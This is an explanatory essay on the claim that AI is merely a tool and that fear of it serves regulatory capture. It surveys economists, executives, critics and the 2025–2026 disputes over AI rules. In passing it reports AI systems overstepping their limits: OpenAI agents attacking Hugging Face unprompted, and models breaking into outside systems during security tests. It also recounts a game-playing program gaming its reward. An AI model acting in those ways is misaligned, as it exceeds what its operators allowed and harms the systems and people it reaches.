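# The claim that AI is only a tool and that fear of it serves regulation and control

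## What the claim says

Many politicians, investors and scholars hold that artificial intelligence is only a tool, that the fear of it wiping out humanity comes from science fiction, and that this fear serves people who want to regulate or control the technology. Researchers have argued over parts of this view since at least 2012. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay asking his own industry to slow down. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI, and that a swarm of AI programs from a rival company, OpenAI, had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to (Amodei, 2026). Two days later President Donald Trump replied on social media that AI destroying humanity "is a HOAX" and that a "SICK conspiracy" was under way against AI and data centers, according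 to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026).

Trump's posts, like many calmer versions of the same view, make three claims without separating them. The tool claim is that AI is a tool with no goals of its own, which does good or harm depending on who uses it. The fiction claim is that the fear of extinction comes from novels and films, and that nothing anyone has observed supports it. The motive claim is that the fear brings power or money to people who want to regulate or control AI. These claims rest on different kinds of evidence, and many people in the debate accept one while rejecting another.

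### Some terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future, such as a world in which people survive but never again have a say in what happens to them. This debate is about existential risk from AI, and most of the public quarrel is about extinction. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement that begins, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" (*AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023).

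A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was one in March 2023 but no longer is. A law that covers only frontier models binds a handful of companies rather than everybody who builds or uses AI, so a good deal of lobbying is about which models a law should cover.

Regulatory capture is when rules or regulators serve the regulated industry, or its largest firms, instead of the public. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in a post for the computing magazine Communications of the ACM, described it as "governments making rules that entrench the incumbents, whilst doing too little for humanity". In the textbook example, getting a licence takes a large legal department and months of testing, and a firm that can already manage both may welcome the requirement.

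### Who gains

The motive claim varies considerably with who makes it. In its most common form, the large AI companies benefit. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also said the company was chiefly responsible for a wave of state regulation that was hurting start-ups (Pietsch, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, 2025). Vice President JD Vance was milder in September 2026, telling reporters that so many frontier companies "begging the government to regulate them" felt to him like "a bit of a Trojan horse" (Associated Press, *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a ‘SICK conspiracy’*, 2026).

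Companies might also gain from fear of AI without any new rule, because a product that could end the world sounds powerful. Alberto's newsletter essay *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* lists "a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO" (Anthropic's planned sale of shares to the public) among the current readings of Amodei's proposal. Amodei mentions in his own essay that Anthropic's support for regulation has brought accusations of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture.

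Other versions say that the fear benefits a rival state. Within days of each other, Trump wrote that only China was happy about the campaign against AI and data centers, and the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, described the call to slow down as an attempt to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony" and to shut China out of the governance of AI, in a passage that Alberto quotes. In a domestic version, the fear benefits one's own government, because officials who persuade the public that software could kill everyone then have a reason to watch who runs what on which computers.

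In the remaining version of the claim, a movement benefits from the fear. Basu (2026) writes in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Sacks has described a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden officials, and that Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested the September alarm was a coordinated "psyop" (psychological operation) tied to election season. Trump used stronger wording in a post that appears in Hindustan Times' *‘Will be bigger than internet’*. He wrote that the people who warn about AI are the same ones who warned about climate change, and called them "Revolutionaries for a Bad and Evil Cause".

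These versions are hard to reconcile. When Sacks alleges regulatory capture, he assumes that regulation would enrich Anthropic. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". If he is right that regulation would ruin AI companies, they cannot be the ones who benefit, at least from the rules he had in mind, and people who say they do would have to name someone else.

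### Holding one part without the others

The claim that AI is only a tool does not settle whether AI is dangerous. Its best-known early statement comes from Holden Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, from 2012. Karnofsky, then co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was explaining why he would not recommend donations to the institute, which worked on the dangers of advanced AI. His example was Google Maps, which scores many routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. Tool AI, in this sense, gives information or output and leaves the choice of action to a person. An AI agent, by contrast, pursues a goal over several steps and acts on its surroundings with little supervision.

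Karnofsky thought people should, by default, picture very capable AI as a tool. He also called reducing existential risk "a fairly promising area for philanthropy", and he put the chance of disaster above 90 percent if someone switched on a vastly superhuman agent, even one whose designers had done their best to make it friendly. He saw tools as a way to avoid a danger he believed was real.

Calling AI a tool need not be an argument against regulating it, since cars and scalpels are tools and are regulated. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023 to think of GPT-4 as "a tool, not a creature", and a little later said that if the technology goes wrong, "it can go quite wrong". At the same hearing, Christina Montgomery of IBM said that "AI is just a tool" and then asked Congress for rules on its riskier uses. Both passages are in Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*.

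People who agree that the danger is real also accuse each other of sounding like science fiction. In a January 2026 essay that was itself a long warning, Amodei complained that some earlier warnings used language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction" and asked for extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. Mowshowitz, a commentator more worried than Amodei, quotes the passage in *On The Adolescence of Technology* and objects that in places it attacks a straw man.

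Someone can believe both that the danger is real and that the proposed rules are self-serving. Marcus told the same Senate hearing that he was increasingly worried about AI. Weeks later, in *Controlling AI*, Marcus (2023) was "really, really worried" about regulatory capture. Vance said that the administration was concerned about AI in the same remarks that mentioned a Trojan horse. The critic Dave Karpf agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic is winning that race and preparing to sell shares. He does not want Amodei, its chief executive, to set the pace, even if Amodei's concern is genuine.

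Someone can also think that the danger is imaginary but that the people who warn of it are sincere. Yann LeCun, an AI scientist who has long dismissed the fear of extinction, partly takes this view in a post that the forum thread *Regulate Us!* reproduces. He accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind of attempting regulatory capture. He also accused the scientists who shared the fear, among them Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, of fear-mongering and of "giving ammunition" to the lobbyists. But he attributed the attempted capture to the three executives, and scientists can help lobbyists in good faith.

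### Three camps

The claim has an odd mix of supporters, which a study of the rhetoric of AI risk helps explain. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) sorts participants in the debate into existential-risk proponents, accelerationists (who want AI to develop as fast as possible) and critical AI scholars (who study the harm AI does now, such as surveillance, racial bias and the exploitation of workers). The study compares one manifesto from each group on four points: the future it describes, whose values and interests it puts first, the role it gives to science and technology, and how far people can still change the course of events.

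| Group | Text | Future it describes | Who should steer | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential-risk proponents | Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *The Problem* (2025) | Superhuman AI with the wrong goals disempowers or kills everyone | Governments acting together, with a global "off switch" | Catastrophe |
| Accelerationists | Marc Andreessen, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) | Technology brings growth and abundance | Markets and entrepreneurs | Stagnation |
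| Critical AI scholars | Distributed AI Research Institute, *Research Philosophy* (2022) | Technology serves marginalised communities, and some systems stay unbuilt | The communities that AI affects | Deeper inequality |

(The Machine Intelligence Research Institute is the later name of the Singularity Institute that Karnofsky criticised. Andreessen is a venture capitalist.)

Accelerationists and critical scholars both reject the extinction story and distrust the people who tell it, but they disagree about regulation. Andreessen's manifesto links caution about technology with Frankenstein and the Terminator and treats regulation as an obstacle. The critical scholars want regulation aimed at present harm, and Oldenburg and Papyshev credit them with some influence on the European Union's AI Act. So if a person calls fear of AI a distraction or a sales pitch, you can't infer much about which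 laws they would vote for.

The study's main finding is that all three camps are determinists of a sort, since each treats the future as fixed unless the world adopts its own remedy. The finding is weaker than it sounds, because "disaster unless we act" is a conditional forecast that gives a person who believes it a reason to act, whereas a strict determinist would have none. One manifesto per group is also little evidence, given how manifestos are written. Amodei, for example, fits the scheme poorly. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects the picture of AI as a roll of dice with a fixed probability of disaster, and argues that the size of the risk depends on what builders and societies choose to do.

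Oldenburg and Papyshev would rather have governments watch what AI systems actually do, try out rules on a small scale and revise them. They acknowledge the objection that governments would learn too late if the first major failure were irreversible. They reply that most AI failures so far have been visible and correctable, and compare this to how nuclear regulators learned from accidents and near misses. They leave open whether the comparison holds.

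### A short chronology

- 2012: Karnofsky argues that the Singularity Institute has neglected the difference between tools and agents, and two of its leading figures, Luke Muehlhauser and Eliezer Yudkowsky, publish replies.
- March 2023: An open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), asks all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.
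- 16 May 2023: Altman proposes to the Senate subcommittee an agency that would license the most powerful AI systems, as shown in PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2023).
- 30 May 2023: The Center for AI Safety releases its statement on extinction, with the signatures of Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.
- September 2024: After a long fight, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoes SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm.
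- 14 October 2025: Sacks accuses Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture through fear.
- 12 to 14 September 2026: Amodei calls for pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, and Trump calls the fear a hoax.
- 29 September 2026: Trump and the leaders of the largest AI companies sign a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside audits, an event covered in Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*.
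- November 2026: Amodei publishes principles for AI legislation, which include a speed limit on AI that improves itself, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.
- 3 December 2026: Officials and the companies agree on dates for carrying out the accord, with an external auditor due by the end of the month, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports.

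### Open questions

The claim about motive depends largely on how AI companies behave, including which rules they have asked for and which they have fought. Marcus (2025), in *Two Years Ago Today in AI History*, says that Altman went back to the Senate two years after his licensing proposal and in effect tried to block regulation "at every turn". The claim also raises the questions of why companies that warn of catastrophe do not slow down on their own, whether talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI does now, and whether the measures that might prevent extinction would require surveillance and central power. A further, logical question is how much the fact that somebody profits from a warning tells us about whether the warning is true.

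Judging the fiction claim requires knowing how earlier alarms about new technology turned out and what, if anything, an idea's earlier appearance in novels proves. The tool claim is partly technical. It depends on how a tool differs from an agent, whether people who could build either would build only tools, and which word fits the AI systems in use at the end of 2026.

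## The free-market case: large companies use fear to shut out rivals

Three weeks after Altman asked the Senate for an agency to license the most powerful AI systems, Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in start-ups, published *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), an essay against AI regulation. *Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’* (Shin, 2023) reports that he told an interviewer he had to write it because a "hysterical freakout" about AI had reached Washington and Brussels. The essay is the best-known statement of the free-market version of the motive claim. In this version, large AI companies encourage fear because it leads to regulation, which keeps out competitors.

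Andreessen sorts the people who want AI regulation into two groups, whose names he borrows from economics. The "Baptists" sincerely believe in the danger. The "Bootleggers" are chief executives who would make more money if regulation created a "cartel of government-blessed AI vendors", protected from start-ups and open-source software. He thinks the Bootleggers win, and his example is banking. After the financial crisis of 2008, reformers wanted to break up the banks that were "too big to fail". Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, but the big banks used it to serve their own interests, and by 2023, he writes, the same banks were much larger. Under his plan for AI, large companies would build as fast as they can but get no protection from competition. Start-ups would face no obstacles and receive no help, and open-source AI would be free of regulatory barriers.

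Open source matters most to the scientists who share this suspicion. In this debate, the term mostly means that a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training, so anyone can download, change and run it. Yann LeCun was chief AI scientist at Meta, which released its Llama models this way, when he accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of attempting regulatory capture in October 2023. Their three companies and Microsoft had formed an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum (Fortune, 2023). In a post that *Regulate Us!* reproduces, LeCun warned of a catastrophe in which "a small number of companies will control AI". He expected that if regulation killed open-source AI, a few firms on the American West Coast and in China would control people's "entire digital diet" (quoted in DailyAI).

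Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, objected mainly to licensing, which he called a "massively, colossally dumb idea". He told an Australian newspaper that some large technology companies were creating fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open source (SiliconANGLE, 2023). *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* compares AI to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a car or an armed drone. Ng thinks it makes sense to regulate the car and the drone but not motors above a certain horsepower. He wants the same for AI, with rules for medical devices and lending software, stricter rules for products that reach many people, and none that apply to a model merely because it is large. Licensing, he warns, would let big companies "pull up the ladder" behind them. The comparison depends on the claim that AI is only a tool, since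 a motor does nothing until somebody builds it into a machine. Ng does not oppose all regulation. He asks Congress to make the largest platforms disclose more, and he accepts that some people who warn of catastrophe are sincere.

Statements by OpenAI's leaders gave these critics some evidence. In an interview earlier in 2023, Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, explained why it had stopped publishing its models. He expected open release to become dangerous, but said safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side" (quoted in Fortune, September 2023). Altman told the Senate that he did not want to slow down start-ups or open-source projects, but added, "We still need them to comply with things."

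### Why a company might ask for regulation

Companies normally complain about regulation, so it is puzzling when one asks for it. George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, gave the classic explanation in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). He argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its own regulation, and that this regulation mainly benefits the industry.

Stigler argued that established firms prefer rules that keep out new competitors over cash subsidies, because a subsidy attracts new firms, which then take a share of it. His example was the quotas on oil imports, which cost Americans about $5 billion a year, when half as much in cash would have suited the industry equally well. When Stigler wrote, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not let in a single new major carrier since its creation in 1938. In trucking, the number of licensed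 carriers kept falling, even though the freight they hauled grew and would-be truckers filed more than 5,000 applications a year for new certificates.

Stigler's own evidence only partly supports his thesis. He examined the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. States allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned many trucks, and where the railways mostly ran long hauls, on which trucks hardly competed with them. Both results fit his theory. But states also allowed heavier trucks where the roads were better, which is a good reason in the public interest. When the government handed out the oil quotas, the smallest refiners got 11.4 percent of their daily input and the largest got 3.8 percent, because small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. A retrospective in ProMarket puts overclaiming first among the weaknesses of Stigler's article.

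Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* added moral campaigners to this account in 1983, and Andreessen took his two groups from it. In the 1970s, Yandle had reviewed proposed federal rules for a government council, hoping to get rid of the wasteful ones. He was surprised that some people in the affected industries were afraid he would succeed. He compared them to bootleggers, who support laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays because the closures remove their legal competitors for the day. Baptists support the same laws on moral grounds.

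Yandle returned to the idea sixteen years later, in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, and stressed that bootleggers care more about the details of a rule than its principle. They support a ban on selling alcohol on Sundays, but would never support a ban on drinking it. His best example is the Clean Air Act of 1977, which required every new coal-fired power station to install expensive scrubbers, even if it burned clean coal. Most environmental groups celebrated, and so did producers of dirty coal in the eastern United States, because the rule removed the advantage of western producers, whose coal was cleaner. Yandle advises looking for rules that treat newcomers more strictly than existing firms, or that prescribe a particular technology when they could prescribe a result.

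A rule can raise a firm's profit even if the firm bears part of the cost. Steven Salop and David Scheffman worked out when this happens in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). A firm's profit is (p − c) × q, where p is the price, c is the firm's average cost per unit and q is the number of units it sells. A rule that burdens every firm raises c, but it may also force weaker rivals to produce less or close, which raises p. If p rises by more than c, the firm earns more on each unit, and it may also gain its rivals' customers. Salop and Scheffman note that a compulsory product standard can shut rivals out while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

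The two economists and Warren Schwartz then applied this to regulation in *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation* (1984). In their model, the price depends on what it costs to supply one more unit. A fixed cost, such as a yearly audit, doesn't change that cost, so it doesn't affect the price as long as the same firms stay in the market. But it can push firms out or keep new ones from entering, because they compare the price with their whole average cost, including the audit. The model has another condition that matters for AI. If customers can get the same thing elsewhere at the old price, the price can't rise and the scheme fails.

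### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. Suppose a law makes AI developers run safety tests and file reports, at a fixed cost of $10 million a year.

| Yearly revenue | Cost as a share of revenue, no exemption | Cost as a share of revenue, firms below $500 million exempt |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| $500 million | 2% | 2% |
| $50 million | 20% | 0% |

Without the exemption, the tests and reports would probably cost the firm with $50 million more than its entire profit, and investors considering similar firms would reconsider. The giant would also lose $10 million, but if its sales stayed the same, it could recover the money by raising prices by only 0.02 percent.

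A large company can't raise prices, however many start-ups fail, if its customers can download a free open model that is nearly as good. A company that wanted to profit from regulation would therefore want the rules to cover open models too, so LeCun and Ng have good reason to watch that part of any proposal.

A licence can be much worse for a newcomer than a fixed cost, because the regulator can refuse it or take a year to decide. By July 2026 Amodei, Altman and Hassabis had each proposed some form of outside certification for frontier models, and Amodei wanted a federal agency with the power to block a release. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) pointed out that the three men's companies already had the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to handle certification, and that start-ups and open-source developers would find it much harder.

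### Sacks, Clark and the small-firm exemption

The quarrel of October 2025 began with a speech by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, which he published as *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025). He recalled seeing frightening shapes in his dark bedroom as a child, then turning on the light and finding a pile of clothes on a chair. With AI, he said, we turn on the light and find "a real and mysterious creature", while some people spend enormous sums to convince the public that it is "just a tool". He said that Anthropic's newest model sometimes behaved as though it knew what it was. He also described a 2016 experiment in which a program learned to drive a boat in a racing game. The program never finished the race and instead kept circling to collect points, crashing and catching fire as it went.

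The next day, Sacks replied to a post by Clark with the accusation of regulatory capture that Pietsch reported. The speech is weak evidence of a plot against start-ups, because Clark did not ask for licences or for limits on who may build AI. He urged the public to force companies like his own to publish what they know about AI's effects on jobs and mental health, and about systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. But Sacks could fairly point to another passage, where Clark says that a public crisis gives policymakers "air cover" for more ambitious measures.

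Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. He compared transparency rules to labels on food and medicine, and said simple rules now could prevent a heavy-handed reaction like the one the nuclear industry faced. He also wanted thresholds that would protect start-ups. In a reply on X quoted by Gizmodo, he told Sacks that working with start-ups had changed Anthropic's views on regulation and on the importance of a federal standard.

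Sacks wanted a common standard too. In December he complained that "50 different states running in 50 different directions" would be hard on small companies, in an interview that Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Czar Unsure on Targeting California* (2025) covers. They differ over what a national rule should demand. By August 2026 Sacks had left his post and was saying that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences and are notorious for their queues. Amodei replied that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage, often by exempting firms below a certain revenue or level of spending on training. The exchange is in Kahn (2026), *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*

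An exemption answers the charge Sacks made, which was about start-ups, because compliance costs can't drive out a firm that doesn't have to pay them. In the invented example, the firm with $50 million now pays nothing, and its investors know it will pay nothing for years.

However, the exemption creates a sudden jump in costs at $500 million in revenue. A firm with $499 million pays nothing, but if it earns another million, it must pay $10 million. If the firm keeps a tenth of its revenue as profit, its profit drops at the threshold from about $50 million to $40 million, and its revenue has to reach $600 million before its profit recovers. Some firms will stop growing just below the threshold, and others will sell themselves to a giant that already pays for the tests. A firm at the threshold also pays a hundred times as large a share of its revenue as the giant does, just when it might have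 become a serious rival. Lawmakers can make the jump smaller by phasing in the duties. LawAI (2025), a legal research group, advised California to combine thresholds based on computing power with carve-outs and tiered requirements.

Rules that exempt small companies are hard to apply to developers of open-weight models. A revenue test may exempt a small laboratory whose free model millions of people use, but cover Meta, whose revenue comes mostly from advertising. An exempt start-up can also depend on a free model from a company that isn't exempt. If that company stops publishing its models, the start-up's costs go up even though the rules don't apply to it. Open-weight developers also can't meet some duties, however much they spend, because nobody can recall a model once others have copied it.

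This problem became urgent in July 2026, when the Chinese model Kimi K3 reached the frontier with open weights. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that Amodei asked for mandatory safety testing but not a blanket ban on such models, while Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, rallied Google, OpenAI and others behind a letter in favour of open weights. Signing a letter commits a company to little, but the signatures are at least weak evidence against the suspicion that Google and OpenAI want to get rid of open models.

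A later legislature can also lower the threshold. Andreessen calls the slippery slope "an inevitability", though his evidence comes from social media moderation. Even without a vote, a fixed limit on the amount of computing used in training will cover more firms as computing gets cheaper each year. But Stigler's small refiners did fairly well in politics, and legislators with start-ups in their districts may prefer to raise the threshold.

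### What the argument can predict

The economics is most useful for predicting which companies will support which rules. A company that wants to raise its rivals' costs should back rules that hurt its rivals more than itself, and oppose rules that don't. Anthropic competes chiefly with OpenAI and Google, and a duty to publish safety reports costs all three about the same. To support the charge against a proposal that exempts small firms, Sacks would have to show that its burden falls mainly on open models or on the next firm to approach the frontier. Readers can check this against the bills Anthropic has supported and opposed. The looser form of the charge can't be tested, because it treats a company's support for a rule as proof of capture and its opposition as proof of greed.

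I doubt that compliance costs matter much at the frontier. Clark put the leading companies' combined spending on infrastructure for AI training in 2025 at tens of billions of dollars, and a firm that can raise its share of that will not fail over $10 million in compliance costs. Amodei similarly says that the need for computing power concentrates the industry with or without regulation. Kahn adds that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. That comparison seems weaker to me than it does to him, because restaurants don't need supercomputers or wait for an inspector to approve each new dish, so it doesn't answer Sacks's worry about queues.

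The accusers have financial interests too. Andreessen's firm profits when start-ups flourish, and LeCun's employer gave its models away, so self-interest could explain their opposition to licensing as well as it explains Altman's support. The essayist Alan Jacobs, in notes on Andreessen's essay, complains that Andreessen questions everyone's motives except his own. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, calls Sacks's charge a convenient line for accelerationists.

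Salop and colleagues suggest a stricter test, which rejects the claim that a company backs a rule to shut out rivals unless the rule could plausibly raise rivals' costs and bring the company extra profit. They add that a rule that passes this test may still be a good one, because the same regulation can benefit both some producers and consumers. Drug approval is a standard case. The economist Sam Peltzman observes, in a passage discussed by Conversable Economist (2022), that proving a new drug safe and effective is expensive and that large manufacturers bear the cost more easily than small ones. Their advantage is not evidence that untested drugs are safe.

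Andreessen doesn't draw that conclusion about AI either. He writes that Bootleggers use the Baptists as cover "even when the Baptists are right", and that both groups' arguments deserve an answer on their merits. He answers that AI has no goals and will no more come alive than a toaster will, and that people who fear extinction offer no testable hypothesis.

Ng puts the chance that a leading AI system will adopt a goal that involves wiping out humanity in the next hundred years at less than 1 in 1,000. He multiplies this by a 1 in 100 chance that other AI systems fail to stop it and a 1 in 100 chance that it gains the means, and gets 1 in 10 million. Ng presents this as an illustration of method, and the method is reasonable, but each figure has to be the chance of a step given that the earlier steps have happened. If the leading systems share a flaw, the systems Ng counts on to raise the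 alarm may fail along with the first. He also assumed that advanced systems are already disposed to obey the law and avoid harm. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems during security tests, according to Axios. Those break-ins came nowhere near causing extinction, but they make Ng's first figure harder to defend.

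## The critical scholars' case: talk of doom sells AI and hides present harm

The critical scholars distrust fear of AI for nearly the opposite reason to Sacks and Andreessen. They think it protects AI companies from rules about the harm those companies do now. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist, made this case in a 2023 *Scientific American* essay that asked readers to focus on real harm instead of "end-of-humanity hype". Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, objects that the people warning about AI also invest heavily in AI companies. She doubts anyone who switches from praising AI's potential to warning of its dangers, according to a summary of her remarks in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025).

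In this version of the motive claim, talk of doom advertises the power of AI companies' products, makes their staff the experts whom journalists and ministers consult, and moves attention from bias, labour, fraud and monopoly to a distant future. All of this could happen without anybody planning it.

### Fear as advertising

Critics argue that warnings of doom help sell AI, because a program capable of killing everyone could presumably also handle an insurance claim. The New Republic's *Someone Should Maybe Do Something About the AI Apocalypse, Right?* (September 2026) says the industry keeps telling people that its technology could kill them all because this "excites investors". By June 2026, critics had been accusing Anthropic of "doom marketing" for years, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). That month, days after filing confidentially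 to go public, the company suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development, provided its rivals agreed and someone could enforce the agreement.

The newsletter Slow Boring explains why a warning about AI might please investors. To most people, those who fear AI and those who are wildly optimistic about it both seem to say that AI will be enormously powerful. For an investor, the opposite view is that AI is a bubble. A chief executive who warns of catastrophe therefore contradicts the opinion that would hurt his company's valuation most.

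Matt Stoller, who writes about monopoly, accuses the companies of doing this deliberately. In *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, Stoller (2026) says that executives "engineered a slow-motion panic" in the weeks before Anthropic's IPO, which was about to make many of the worriers rich. He adds that the companies were probably losing money and faced cheap Chinese competition, and that they wanted to use the panic to write their own rules.

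Stoller's evidence that anyone engineered the panic is mostly its timing. The best-known alarm that month came from Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who resigned from Anthropic and wrote that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". According to Alexander's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), he probably gave up shares worth millions of dollars by leaving, which counts against the idea that his warning was meant to sell AI. Later news also weakened Stoller's remark about losses. Two days after he first published the essay on 11 September, Anthropic reportedly disclosed its second profitable quarter in a row, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026). Stoller's complaint that companies want to set their own rules doesn't depend on either point, and can be checked against what they have lobbied for.

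### Who counts as an expert

The science writer Philip Ball was struck by how few journalists asked where Coxon's claims came from. In a 2026 essay for Prospect, he describes a BBC *Newsnight* interview in which Geoffrey Hinton called a more than 10 percent chance of extinction within a decade "not unreasonable". The presenter replied, "Wow. Oh my god." Ball thinks the industry has spent years preparing the public to react this way by cultivating a myth of brilliant men who build things nobody else can understand. In his view, people therefore assume these men must be right when they call their work dangerous, and he calls the result "narrative capture".

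In Ball's essay, Bender similarly complains that journalists listen uncritically to people in the industry, whether they predict paradise or extinction, and either ignore the critics or label them sceptics. She wants many more kinds of expertise in the debate. Ball would add people who study minds, because he thinks much of the fear rests on a mistaken picture of human beings as machines.

This is a fair criticism of how the media covered Coxon, but many people outside the companies worry too. Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half put the chance of human extinction, or of something similarly permanent and severe, at 10 percent or higher. People who find the subject alarming may have been more willing to respond. The survey also doesn't meet Bender's demand, because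 AI researchers are still one kind of expert. They may know more than a sociologist about what the next model will be able to do without knowing more about how a government or an army will use it.

### The harm that goes unnoticed

The attention claim, or distraction argument, is the most common of the three. The journal *Nature* made it in a June 2023 editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes: "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive." According to Swoboda and colleagues, the editorial argued that doomsday talk encourages countries to race each other and lets a small group of technologists dominate the discussion of risks. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, writes in a passage Ball quotes that people lose sight of where power lies when they build rules around "a future fantasy".

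The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, gives the fullest account of the present harms that such talk hides. Its 2025 report *Artificial Power* focuses less on extinction than on "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, usually defined as AI that can do any mental task about as well as a person. The report calls AGI "the argument to end all arguments". If AGI is about to arrive and change everything, whether for good or ill, it seems petty to ask who owns the data centres or how a hiring program treats applicants.

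AI Now wants those to be the main questions. Its examples include AI in immigration enforcement, where it says human rights abuses are common, and software that manages workers and makes their jobs less secure. It also describes New York's MyCity project, which spent millions of dollars of public money on AI that didn't work properly. On monopoly, it observes that the leading AI companies hardly changed between 2023 and 2025, and that the two best-known challengers depended on established giants, OpenAI on Microsoft and Anthropic on Amazon and Google. It wants people to ask whether OpenAI's unaccountable power is good for society instead of whether ChatGPT is useful.

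AI Now's argument is weaker when it calls the industry a bubble. It wrote in 2025 that AI had no profitable uses and that none could be expected soon. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in revenue in the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion in the same months of 2025. Companies may still be spending more on computers than they will earn back. But if AI is a real business, the case about monopoly is stronger.

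### Critics who repeat the sales pitch

Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, coined "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a seller's claims, such as that its software will transform the world, but says the results will be terrible. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) lists the word among those that critical scholars have used against people who fear extinction. Another is "wishful worries", meaning problems that would be nice to have compared with those people actually suffer from.

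Critics of present harm can also help sell AI. Someone who warns that AI will soon take most office jobs is repeating what AI companies tell their customers. Ball counts job losses and help with bioweapons among the real risks, and both are more serious the better AI works. AI Now is more careful, and says that its objections hold whether or not the technology works well. For example, a lending program that wrongly turns people down harms them because it works badly.

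Vinsel's point is a good reason to check a claim before building an argument on it, but it can't show that the claim is false. When OpenAI's programs attacked Hugging Face in 2026, outsiders could examine what had happened, so fears based on that attack don't depend on marketing.

### Sincere and still wrong

In *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, published two days before Amodei's essay, Dave Karpf (2026) says that Coxon and the colleagues who backed him believe every word of their warnings, though he doesn't think anyone else should. He argues that nearly everyone in AI safety belongs to the Rationalist community, which formed online to learn to think more clearly. In his account, members' careers, fortunes and love affairs are all tied to the group, and they have talked each other into the same extreme conclusions. He treats the free advertising as a by-product, and mentions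 the financial columnist Matt Levine, who keeps pointing out that "so powerful that it might just end the world" is an excellent sales pitch.

This version fits the facts better than Stoller's. It explains why someone would leave a well-paid job to deliver a warning, though Karpf expected Coxon to find another job within a week. It also explains Amodei's history. Alexander links to a 62-page discussion from October 2013 in which Amodei debated how to deal with the danger of superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person). Amodei wasn't working in technology at the time, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed.

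But Karpf's explanation covers only some of the people who worry. Hinton and Bengio spent decades in academic research on neural networks before they raised the alarm, and the researchers in the 2024 survey can't all be Rationalists. Karpf's claim that the community opposes government regulation is also too sweeping, since Amodei has asked for a federal agency with the power to block a model's release.

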